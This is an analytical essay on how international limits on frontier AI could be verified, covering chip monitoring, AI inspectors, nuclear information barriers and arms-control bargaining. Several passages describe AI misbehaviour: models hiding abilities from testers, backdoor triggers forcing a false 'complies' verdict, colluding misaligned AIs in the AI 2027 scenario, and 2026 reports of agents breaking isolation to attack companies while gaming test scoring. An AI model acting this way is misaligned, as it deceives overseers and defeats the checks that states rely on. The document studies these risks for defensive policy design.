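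Human sources may be the best way to find a secret project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering whistleblowers money, anonymity, and asylum for their families. As a model, it cites an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For inspecting suspicious sites, it cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors visit any facility at short notice and gives the host no right to refuse. No country has used that power, so there is little evidence of how it would work against an unwilling host.

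AI could help with verification even without a treaty. Intelligence agencies already collect satellite images and trade data without the other side's permission, and AI could examine far more of this material than human analysts can. It could check images of a new building against data on local power lines, chip imports and job advertisements, and update the comparison every day.

The results would be leads that people have to investigate. If an AI examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false leads. Better AI could reduce that number, but it would still have to work from the traces a project had left. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found a site if one existed. States could measure this by having the AI search for real data centres without being told their locations, though those sites would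 be easier to find than ones a government had tried to hide.

### Whether a model has the properties claimed for it

For example, an agreement might allow a developer to release a model only if it cannot help people make biological weapons. Inspectors would have to test the model, confirm that it was the one the developer used, and decide what the results implied.

A chip feature called confidential computing could help with the first two steps. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the inspector supplies encrypted tests. The chip allows only a program that both sides have approved to use them, and then signs the result, so the developer does not see the tests in advance and the inspector does not get the model. The chip could also confirm that the tested model is the same one the developer uses in its products, which would prevent the developer from submitting a weaker one for inspection.

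The UK AI Security Institute has piloted some of this technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. Ansari reports that existing versions do not support work spread over many chips, although Nvidia says it plans to add this. The technology therefore suits small tests between parties that partly trust each other, but it is not ready for rival states to use in testing the largest models.

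The tests themselves are a more fundamental problem. Scher notes that evaluators cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A low score may therefore mean that a model lacks an ability, that the test failed to draw it out, or that the model concealed it. Even an accurate score is useful only if the rule uses a good measure of danger. Baker and colleagues point out that a model can stay under an agreed compute limit or test score and still be dangerous.

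AI could contribute more to testing models than to counting chips. An AI evaluator could question a model for days, follow up on suspicious answers, write new tests and train the model further to try to bring out hidden abilities.

An AI evaluator could also protect secrets better than a human one, because inspectors could delete it after the test, whereas they would remember any training method they saw themselves. The sealed computer might release only "pass" or "fail". A thousand such answers contain at most 1,000 bits, while a model with a trillion eight-bit parameters contains eight trillion. But a "fail" alone gives the developer little to respond to, so the two sides would need a procedure for revealing more when they disagreed.

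As in other inspections, people could check an accusation more easily than a clean result. If an AI evaluator got a model to design a dangerous virus, experts could examine the design under controlled conditions. If the evaluator failed to get such a design, a better evaluator might still succeed.

### Whether banned research is going on

Research is harder to monitor than large training runs because much of it needs few chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models took so little compute to develop that no known method could reliably find every group of chips large enough for the work. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers have to test them on more chips, which makes the work easier to detect.

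Scher lists 28 ways to check or support compliance with a research ban. Eight target secret projects, twelve target declared organisations and five target the use of declared chips. The other three would stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. He is unsure how well a ban could be verified overall.

Several of the methods are old. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and a treaty body could do the same at AI companies. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance, which would prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough to monitor. Scher guesses that criminal penalties alone would cut effort on such research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative.

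Scher expects automated methods to work best in declared organisations. In AI-assisted code review, an AI would read all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents. It would report only possible violations to inspectors, such as a program that contained a new training algorithm. Developers already use similar tools to find bugs. Human inspectors could not read so much material, and would learn many trade secrets if they tried.

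The reviewing AI would have to be good at recognising banned research, resistant to manipulation by the people it monitored, and without any tendency to sabotage the inspection. Inspectors would also need proof that it had reviewed all the code and that nobody had substituted a more lenient version of the AI. Li and colleagues' test of AI monitors suggests that a reviewer would miss some violations, although it would have many chances to detect a violation that lasted for months.

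AI could also check whether large training runs use methods that were unknown when the ban began. Suppose a secret team discovers a better algorithm using a small group of hidden chips. To get the full benefit, the team would want to train a model in a large data centre, but the largest ones would be under inspection. A reviewer who found an unfamiliar method there would have reason to ask where it came from. This would limit how much the team could gain from the method, though the team could still use it on its hidden chips.

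Another method uses AI to monitor what people and programs ask other AIs to do. Companies already screen requests for prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Scher thinks it would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything. Users might also disguise banned research as ordinary programming, which it can closely resemble.

Automation makes this problem worse for inspectors. A secret project that relies on people has to recruit them, and any of them might talk, whereas one that uses AI to do the research needs only chips and a capable model. Whistleblower programmes and interviews therefore become less useful. The AI that makes automated inspection possible could also make secret research easier. One advantage, according to Scher, is that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than similar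 monitoring of people.

A government could use AI verification tools to suppress legitimate research or spy on political opponents. Inspectors could reduce this danger by limiting what the AI reports and requiring approval from several countries before anyone sees more, but each safeguard would make some violations harder to investigate.

### Designing the equipment and installing it

Besides reading records, searching images and testing models, AI could help invent better inspection equipment. Some of the open problems that Baker and colleagues list have fairly clear measures of success, such as confirming that a scan of a chip matches its published design and predicting how much power a given computing task should use. Reducing the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require is a similar problem. Research agents have done well on problems of this kind, where people can define a score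 in advance.

But a finished design still has to reach the world's data centres. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters inside chips, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. The whole process would take 5.5 to eight years. If AI only made development ten times faster, the process would still take about 4.2 to 4.4 years.

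The second stage is slow because companies keep using the chips they already have. If the world's total chip capacity doubled every year, and every new chip had a meter, chips without meters would still make up about 6% of capacity after four years. Factories also need time to prepare for a new design and mass-produce it. Even part of the development stage may be hard to speed up, because engineers have to make test chips and let skilled attackers try to break them.

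Network taps and power sensors could be ready sooner, since some versions would work with existing chips. Technicians would still have to visit each data centre, fit the devices and seal them against tampering. Both sides would want to examine the devices first, one to make sure they detect violations and the other to make sure they don't steal secrets.

Governments that want an agreement quickly could switch off every chip that inspectors cannot yet monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback for declared sites, and it needs no new technology beyond a way to confirm that the chips stay off. It would be expensive, because those chips might be running services that companies and hospitals depend on. The longer the monitoring equipment takes to arrive, the more computing would be lost under a strict agreement.

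A state must consent to all of these checks, including those at data centres its army may use. AI might make consent easier to get by designing inspections that reveal less, but the state would still decide. Ansari warns that waiting could make chips harder to track, because a few companies now make nearly all of them and that may not last.

People would also have to decide what an unclear result means. If a power meter shows more activity than a data centre's operator reported, the meter may be faulty, or the operator may have made a mistake or be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then if necessary moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive inspections, a temporary shutdown of the chips involved and partial penalties. AI could prepare the evidence for each step within hours, but governments would still need to agree on how long the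 accused state had to reply and whether its chips could keep running in the meantime.

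## Whether rival states could trust an AI inspector

Several of the checks AI could carry out involve reading a rival's code and training logs. A government that let foreign inspectors do this might give away the methods behind its lead. An AI inspector is an AI system that examines another party's code, logs, models or sites and reports whether they comply. It could read everything but report only "complies" or "does not comply", and the two governments could then erase it. This would let each government check on the other without learning its secrets.

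People cannot prove that they have forgotten something, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out, so a state that admits human inspectors has to rely on their discretion. This is true even under the draft treaty that includes *Article X*, from the website If Anyone Builds It. Under that treaty, both sides approve the inspectors, who may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. Software could also keep hidden copies of what it inspects, unless the hardware prevents it.

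An article in Lawfare suggests using cryptographic methods for a treaty between the United States and China. These would also protect secrets, but they are far too slow for running a large AI model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites one that takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) from a fairly small language model. At that speed, a one-page report of 500 tokens would take about 42 hours.

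In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose running an ordinary model in a sealed environment so that it can act as the neutral third party that rival states lack. They acknowledge that this gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, because it depends on how the model behaves rather than on a mathematical proof.

### One inspection from start to finish

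Suppose country A wants to know whether country B's largest training run used a banned algorithm. Published designs suggest how an inspection could work:

1. The two countries agree on the question, the model, its exact instructions, the files it will read and the answers it may give. Here the permitted answers are "complies", "does not comply" and "cannot tell".
2. Both sides examine the machine that will run the model. Shumailov and colleagues suggest X-raying purpose-built hardware and comparing it with the blueprints. The machine has no network connection and sits inside a shield that blocks radio signals.
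3. B loads its code and logs. A cannot see them, but it holds cryptographic fingerprints that B handed over during the training run. The machine checks that the files still match.
4. The machine calculates a fingerprint of the inspection software, adds a random number that A has just chosen, and signs both with a secret key built into the chip. The signature tells A that the approved software is running, and the random number shows that B is not replaying an old signature.
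5. The AI reads the files. If something seems to be missing, it asks for it on a standard form, so that the request reveals little.
6. A simple separate device releases one of the three answers at a time fixed in advance. Otherwise, the length of the analysis might reveal something about the code.
7. Staff cut the power and destroy any storage. According to Shumailov and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have no built-in way to guarantee that they keep nothing, so operators have to turn them off and on again.

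If the answer is "does not comply", the agreement needs a further step, such as showing the relevant lines of code to a few people both countries have approved.

The AI can judge only the files it receives, so A would still need the other checks on B's chips and logs. B might also evade inspectors by moving the work to an organisation that is not registered as an AI developer, a tactic listed in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

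### What each side has to believe

Country A has to believe nobody has rigged the verdict. Country B might swap the model, tamper with the machine, or hide text in its own code that manipulates the model. The model might also contain a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. For example, a certain phrase in B's code could make the model output "complies" regardless of its other input.

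Country B has to believe that its secrets will not leak and that A has not built the inspector to make false accusations. A single answer, chosen from three, reveals very little, but the answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish between more than a million possibilities. *Article X* would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If A could ask about a different training technique each time, it might learn a lot about B's methods, so B would want a say in the questions.

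Secrets could also leak through side channels, such as the machine's power use or the timing of its operations. Duddu and He don't study these attacks. They also assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia. Two hospitals might accept that, but China would have good reason not to trust an American chip with its most valuable code. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides trusted.

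Duddu and He built a working prototype with three small language models. In one test, the model had to answer questions about a private document without revealing certain sensitive words. Without safeguards, adversarial questions extracted those words in 57% to 100% of attempts. After further training, and with a second AI checking and rewriting suspicious answers, the rate fell to about 1%. An inspector limited to three possible answers could not repeat the words at all. But the safeguards sometimes made the models less accurate. When one model had to find what several private lists had in common, its accuracy score fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

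*NDAI Agreements* (2025) models a similar problem in business. An inventor wants to show an idea to an investor without losing it, so AI agents examine the idea and negotiate inside secure hardware. If the idea is worth more than the hardware can fully protect, the inventor can still benefit by revealing part of it. A state with a very valuable training method might likewise withhold its most sensitive files, and those could be the files an inspector most needs to see.

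*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. Each side relies on its own small, simple devices to compare results and control what information leaves, while separate hardware does the heavy calculation. Rival states could apply this idea to an AI inspection by running the same model on two computers, one supplied by each country, and comparing the outputs. A mismatch would suggest a fault or tampering. If the outputs matched, that would show the computers had run the agreed model correctly, but not that the model was honest.

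### Information barriers in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem with warheads. A warhead's radiation can help show that it is genuine, but a detailed measurement would also reveal design secrets. In the 1990s, American and Russian laboratories began work on "information barriers", sealed systems that measure the radiation, compare it with agreed thresholds and show only a green or red light. A barrier might check whether a container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than a certain amount.

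From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on an information barrier through the Trilateral Initiative. They demonstrated prototypes and drafted a model agreement, but the two countries never put it into force. Britain and Norway began developing a barrier together in 2007. Inspectors have not yet used one to verify warheads under a treaty.

Specialists call the inspector's confidence in the equipment "authentication" and the host's confidence "certification". The two conflict because the inspector wants to take the machine apart after using it, while the host will not release a machine that has measured a warhead. One solution is to build several identical machines and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. If the host tampered with one of ten machines, and the inspector used one and dismantled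 five others, the inspector would have a 10% chance of using the bad machine and a 50% chance of dismantling it.

This doesn't help if every machine contains the same well-hidden flaw. Researchers at Princeton University therefore based a barrier on a processor from the 1970s, which was unlikely to have been sabotaged decades earlier for this purpose. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. The detectors would be loaded in advance with a hidden pattern that complements a genuine warhead's, so that all genuine warheads give the same uninformative reading. An AI inspector can't avoid the secret this way, because it has to read the code to judge it.

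An AI inspector is also harder to authenticate. The program inside a nuclear information barrier compares a few numbers and can be short enough for both sides to read line by line. A language model has billions of parameters, which nobody can read that way. Random selection could help show that a machine was running the agreed model, but not whether that model would favor one side.

The wider history of nuclear verification is more encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems of each type, although an earlier system repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities. The strongest systems all developed from weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range missiles, where more was at stake. States might similarly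 try out an AI inspector on less sensitive records first. But the nuclear systems succeeded by counting, measuring and watching, which didn't require both sides to trust a machine's reasoning.

### Whose model should do the inspecting

The simplest arrangement is for one country to supply the model, either the inspecting country, A, or the inspected country, B. If A supplies it, A has little reason to fear that it is lenient, but B may suspect that it will make false accusations. Running the model on a sealed machine limits what it can leak but doesn't make its verdict fairer. A also has to put a valuable model on B's territory, where B might try to steal it. If B supplies the model, B's secrets are safer, but A has little reason to believe a verdict of "complies".

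The two countries could instead train a model together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a jointly designed "Evaluations Bot" that would test each country's models. They argue that helping design the bot could give both countries confidence that it has no backdoor and is good enough for the job. They rate using AI in this way, to read sensitive data and release only a harmless result, as moderately feasible within one to four years.

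Joint training doesn't rule out hidden loyalties, because either team could slip harmful examples into a very large set of training data. The model would also have any fault that both teams overlooked. And the teams would have to share some of what they know about training capable models, which rivals might be unwilling to do.

If the inspector were an openly published model, each country could test it for as long as it liked, and both could confirm that the machine was running the published version. Shumailov and colleagues say that fully confirming this on present secure hardware effectively requires an open model. But publishing the model would not remove any loyalties its original developer had built into it, and it would let a cheating country practise fooling it. Suppose each disguised version of a banned program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling the inspector. A country that could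 test 50,000 versions on its own copy would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that worked, and would know which one to use. To make practice less useful, the inspecting country could wait until the other side had committed to its files, then choose at random among many open models and sets of instructions.

The remaining option is for each country to supply its own inspector and require the verdicts to match. This is the closest to normal arms-control practice. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms between two countries, the countries inspected each other without an outside body.

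If a verdict of "complies" requires both inspectors to agree, B's inspector cannot hide a violation by itself, but A's can block that verdict whenever A likes. If a verdict of "does not comply" requires both to agree, B's inspector can block every accusation. Under either rule, the countries need a way to settle disagreements by looking at evidence.

Matching verdicts are also less reassuring if the AI inspectors share blind spots. If two inspectors each miss 20% of violations, 4% would get past both if their errors were independent, but about 11% would if half of each inspector's misses came from a shared fault.

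### Proving to a rival that the inspector is aligned

To rely on an AI's verdict, states need to know that the AI will do its job properly even when nobody is checking. Establishing this is a version of the alignment problem, which the treaty is partly meant to give researchers time to solve. The argument therefore risks being circular, because policing the treaty requires a trustworthy AI, and researchers may need the treaty before they can build an AI they have good reason to trust.

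Evidence that an AI inspector is honest also has to convince a rival state. A developer may trust its model because it has the training records, can study the model's internals and knows the staff who built it. A foreign government may lack all of this, or suspect that the developer has faked it. Even an honest inspector could be useless for a treaty if nobody could prove its honesty to the other side.

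A rival is more likely to accept tests it can run itself, such as staged violations. These can show that an inspector is competent, but they are poor at finding backdoors. If a backdoor's trigger is a string of ten random letters and digits, there are about 3.7 million billion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than a century. Tools that examine a model's internals might find a backdoor more quickly, but both sides would have to trust those tools.

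States can partly avoid this circularity if the inspector can be much less capable than the AI systems the treaty is meant to prevent. They would then need to know only how to check a weaker model on a limited task, not how to align superintelligence. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a model capable enough for some tasks may not be trustworthy, and that models need to become more resistant to manipulation. They also think their verification mechanisms are unlikely to withstand superintelligent AI. An AI inspector may therefore be both useful and possible to trust only within a limited range of capability, much like the "sweet spot" that Carlsmith hopes for in automated safety research.

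*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, illustrates what could happen if governments left this judgement to AI. In one ending, the United States and China have superintelligent AIs that are secretly misaligned. The AIs propose a peace deal in which a shared successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both and serve both countries. They design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and the countries install it under international monitoring. Consensus-1 instead carries out a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and it later kills nearly everyone.

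In the AI 2027 scenario, monitors can check that the new system has replaced the old one, but no human can check what goals the new system has. Using AIs from two rival countries doesn't help, because the AIs have more in common with each other than with the people they work for. Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* calls cooperation between the two AIs implausible, partly because one is much more powerful than the other. The scenario is not evidence that AIs would collude, but if they did, matching verdicts from the two AIs would offer little protection.

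*AI 2027* also describes how such a deal could work if people had solved alignment. Developers who could make a superintelligence follow their own specification could make it follow a treaty instead. As each country replaced its old AIs with ones that follow the treaty, more of its own infrastructure would help enforce the deal, so breaking it would become riskier. This version requires alignment to be solved already, but the inspector was supposed to help buy time to solve it.

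### Present agents and a narrower inspector

Events in 2026 gave governments reasons to doubt that current models would stay within their instructions. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

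OpenAI has also said that its newest model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, developers lose one of their best ways to check the model, and a foreign government has even less information to judge it by.

These incidents involved general agents that could run code and act over long periods. A treaty inspector would be much more limited. It would answer one question using a fixed set of files, choose from three possible answers, and have no network connection or memory of earlier inspections. Shumailov and colleagues argue that such limits reduce the need to rely on a third party's honesty to protect private data. A model on a physically isolated machine would have few ways to attack anything, whatever its goals, but the agents in the July attack were also supposed to be isolated.

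Isolating the inspector does much less to protect its verdict. An inspector can hide a violation with a one-word false report, and secrecy makes that report harder to check. Country A cannot read the inspector's reasoning without learning about Country B's code, so it cannot monitor the inspector the way developers monitor their own models.

A smaller, simpler model might be less likely to contain a backdoor, or might make one easier to find, but it would probably also miss more violations. The models in Duddu and He's prototype made mistakes even when answering questions about short passages. A treaty inspector would have to understand a frontier developer's code, some of which might be deliberately confusing. In Li and colleagues' test of AI monitors, even the best model missed some of the cheating in long research logs.

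States could rely less on an AI inspector's verdict if it pointed them to evidence. It could mark suspicious files for people approved by both sides to examine, while simple programs re-ran a random sample of the logged work regardless of what the AI had concluded. A disloyal or mistaken inspector could still waste time or overlook a violation, but it could not convict or clear a country by itself. The inspected state would have to reveal a few files, and the people who saw them would remember them.

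## Why states that can verify may still not agree

Even if the United States and China both trusted an AI inspector completely, either might still prefer to build superintelligence first. Verification would show each what the other was doing, but an agreement would also depend on what each expects to gain or lose by holding back, and on what else the inspections reveal.

### When holding back is the better choice

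In Carlsmith's race model of March 2026, the risk of human extinction is 50% if country A builds superintelligence first, 60% if country B does, and 10% if neither rushes. How much A must trust B before holding back also depends on what A expects to happen if B rushes. Suppose, for illustration, that A values extinction at 0, an order led by B at 0.2, and an order led by A at 1. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

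A can then expect 0.5 if it rushes alone, 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 if only B rushes, and the average of the two, 0.29, if both rush. If both hold back, A can expect 0.9 × *m*, where *m* is the value to A of the compromise order.

| Value of the compromise to A (*m*) | A's result if both hold back | What would make A hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | A chance of about 40% or more that B is holding back |
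| 0.7 | 0.63 | A chance of about 62% or more that B is holding back |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | A chance of about 24% or more that B would catch A cheating in time to race on equal terms |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | Nothing, because A prefers an open race |

If the compromise is worth 0.9 or 0.7, the situation is a stag hunt, and A will hold back if it is confident enough that B is doing the same. At 0.5 it is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by rushing even if B holds back, so proof that B is complying would not be enough to restrain A. Verification would help only by giving B a chance to respond if A cheated. At 0.3, even perfect verification would not help.

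Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a government that assumes its rival will defect has reason to race, and its racing gives the rival a reason to do the same. He adds that the danger might even be great enough to justify holding back while a rival rushes. Suppose humanity had a 50% chance of surviving a rushed project by country A and a 40% chance of surviving one by country B. If the risks were independent, humanity would have a 20% chance of surviving both projects, compared with 40% if only B rushed. With even odds on who would lead after both rushed, A should stay out of the race if it valued life under B's order at more than a third of life under its own.

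All of this depends on what governments believe about the risk. Suppose the compromise is worth 0.7 to A, and A thinks that going slowly would cut the extinction risk to a fifth of its original level, as in Carlsmith's numbers. Even if A were certain that B was holding back, A would hold back only if it put the extinction risk from building first above about 35%. A government that takes the danger seriously but puts the risk at 10% would still rush.

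Carlsmith points out that a government that sees no risk may not want an agreement at all. Whether it wants one depends partly on its position in the race. If it had an 80% chance of winning, an open race would be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, more than the compromise. If it had only a 20% chance, the race would be worth 0.36, so it would be better off with a treaty that stopped both sides. It would still be tempted to cheat on that treaty, so the other side would need good verification. A leader that doesn't believe in the risk is a harder problem, because it has no reason to sign, and by rushing it gives a worried rival a reason to rush too.

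### Why arms control is rare

Rivals have often failed to make agreements that would have saved money and reduced the danger for both. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating cannot explain this by itself, because a state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors also see things that would be useful in a war, so the openness that proves compliance can make a state less secure.

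In their model, one state might arm secretly while the other monitors it. A deal has to satisfy two requirements. The first is transparency, which means that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unprofitable. If we ignore the small discount for later payoffs, this requires

(*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a month of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects a month of arming that has not succeeded. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if the deal collapsed, and *k* is the monthly cost of trying. *S* is the value the deal creates by avoiding conflict or an arms race. The monitoring state can use that value to reward compliance and withdraw the reward if it discovers cheating.

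Suppose *λ* is 5%, *G* is 100, *k* is 1 and *S* is 20. Monitoring then has to detect at least 16% of monthly attempts. If secret arming became twice as fast, with *λ* at 10%, monitoring would have to detect at least 39%.

The second requirement is security, meaning that the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If that happened once inspections were open enough to detect 30% of attempts, a deal would be possible with the slower kind of arming, at detection rates between 16% and 30%, but not with the faster kind. AI that sped up secret weapons research could therefore destroy an agreement even if inspectors were as good as before.

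Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow more monitoring. This is a strong argument for trying to build inspections that protect secrets. But the result assumes that both states know the stakes and that detected cheating brings a response.

Iraq shows how the two requirements can conflict. After the Gulf War, the United States wanted inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspections. The office that hid the weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the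 United States invaded in 2003. A government that kept inspectors out of a data centre might likewise be protecting its intelligence work, but a rival could easily assume it was hiding a training run.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could count them. They made no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch to making military aircraft, so verification would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down.

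Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they examined account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure includes all spending on those races, whether or not this trade-off caused it. They present good evidence that officials worried about exposure, but it is harder to tell whether those officials would have agreed on everything else without that worry.

AI data centres share features with both the warships and the aircraft. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that large clusters of chips are visible industrial sites, but one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checked the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's (2023) work on technologies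 with both civilian and military uses. AI falls somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

### Three inspections or seven

States with better instruments may still disagree about how much inspection is enough. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the moratorium held for nearly three years, despite doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing, until the Soviet Union began testing again in September 1961.

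Underground tests were the hardest to verify, because seismometers could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year against an American proposal for 20. In November 1961 the Soviets withdrew the offer, saying the West wanted only to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets were again willing to accept two or three.

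In principle, better seismometers could have closed this gap. Suppose ten tremors a year looked suspicious and one of them was a secret test. Seven inspections at randomly chosen sites would have had a 70% chance of finding it. If better instruments had reduced the suspicious tremors to four, three inspections would have had a 75% chance.

Detection did improve. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that Arthur Dean, the head of the American delegation, had said the previous July that international control stations might become unnecessary. The Kennedy administration quickly said that this was not its policy. In the article's view, the United States had tacitly accepted that a treaty needed very few inspections by asking for only seven.

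But the two governments did not agree that science should determine the number of inspections. An earlier American background paper, *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, had rejected any quota based on "a purely political decision". In a meeting described in the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the Soviet negotiator, Kuznetsov, denied any scientific relationship between the number of tremors and the number of inspections. He said that national instruments were sufficient, then read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed no more than two or three inspections, by Soviet invitation. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* also notes a dispute within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections were necessary.

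Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Someone could always propose another way to cheat, such as setting off the explosion in a large enough underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. This method could work, but how well depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of being caught.

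In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a treaty that left out underground tests, according to interviews collected by ADST, an American diplomatic history organisation. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and 21 days later the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They agreed quickly by giving up the part that needed inspectors, and underground testing continued.

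Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so the difference between three and seven inspections does not fully explain why the whole ban failed. But an AI agreement would require the same kind of choice. Governments would have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how likely they must be to detect it, and how soon. Better AI could measure how well a verification system performs, but governments would still have to decide what performance to accept.

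Daley also describes a possible cycle in which fear of spying makes a government restrict what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis might reduce the doubt, but it would also let a rival infer more from the same data.

### Why the INF Treaty allowed inspectors in

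The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals sometimes accept intrusive inspections. It eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Their mobile launchers could move at night and hide from satellites, so the two countries could not check the ban from space alone.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would learn about missiles the treaty did not cover. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and sensitive factories.

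In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed much narrower access. Inspectors would watch only one production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. This arrangement could miss some violations, but American officials judged that it would detect enough. Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting the balance of power.

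Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to a milder conflict between transparency and security. The conflict eased partly because inspections were better designed, which AI might help with today, and partly because Soviet leaders reconsidered what they had to lose.

Politics had also changed on both sides. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a book on arms control, Vaynman argues that rivals are more likely to attempt agreements when domestic upheaval makes them less certain of each other's intentions. A government that is sure its enemy will cheat sees no point in a deal, but if it begins to doubt this, a deal with strong monitoring may be worth the risk. In 1987 American officials were arguing about whether the Soviet Union's new leaders really meant to cooperate, while Soviet advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

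The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for AI. If the sensor made the treaty possible, inventing better sensors is a promising way to get an AI agreement. If the treaty depended mainly on Gorbachev's rise and American doubts about Soviet intentions, better equipment would have achieved little a few years earlier. The history partly supports both explanations. The 1980 proposal was too intrusive for either country, and the later one still needed leaders willing to accept it.

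Good inspections also did not make the agreement permanent. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that the two countries later abandoned the INF Treaty, and that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of another treaty, New START.

### Approving new systems without giving away secrets

The INF inspectors only had to recognise a banned missile. An AI treaty that allowed development to continue safely would need somebody to approve each new level of capability, which requires far more information.

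Carlsmith thinks this could work within one country much as it does for aircraft or medicines. A company would submit a safety case to a regulator, which would keep the company's methods secret from its competitors. The company could keep competing, and the regulator would not have to build any AI itself.

Rival states would find it hard to agree on a regulator that both trust with their secrets. Suppose the United States wanted to train a more powerful model and had to submit its safety case to an international body. The reviewers might need to know how American developers trained the model, how they tested it and why they expected it to stay under control. If some reviewers came from China, or might secretly work for it, American officials would assume the methods would leak.

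If reviewing safety cases leaked better training methods to China, the United States would lose its lead. If China also had a secret project on hidden chips, those methods would let it achieve more with the same hardware. The reviews could therefore shorten the time that the agreement was meant to provide.

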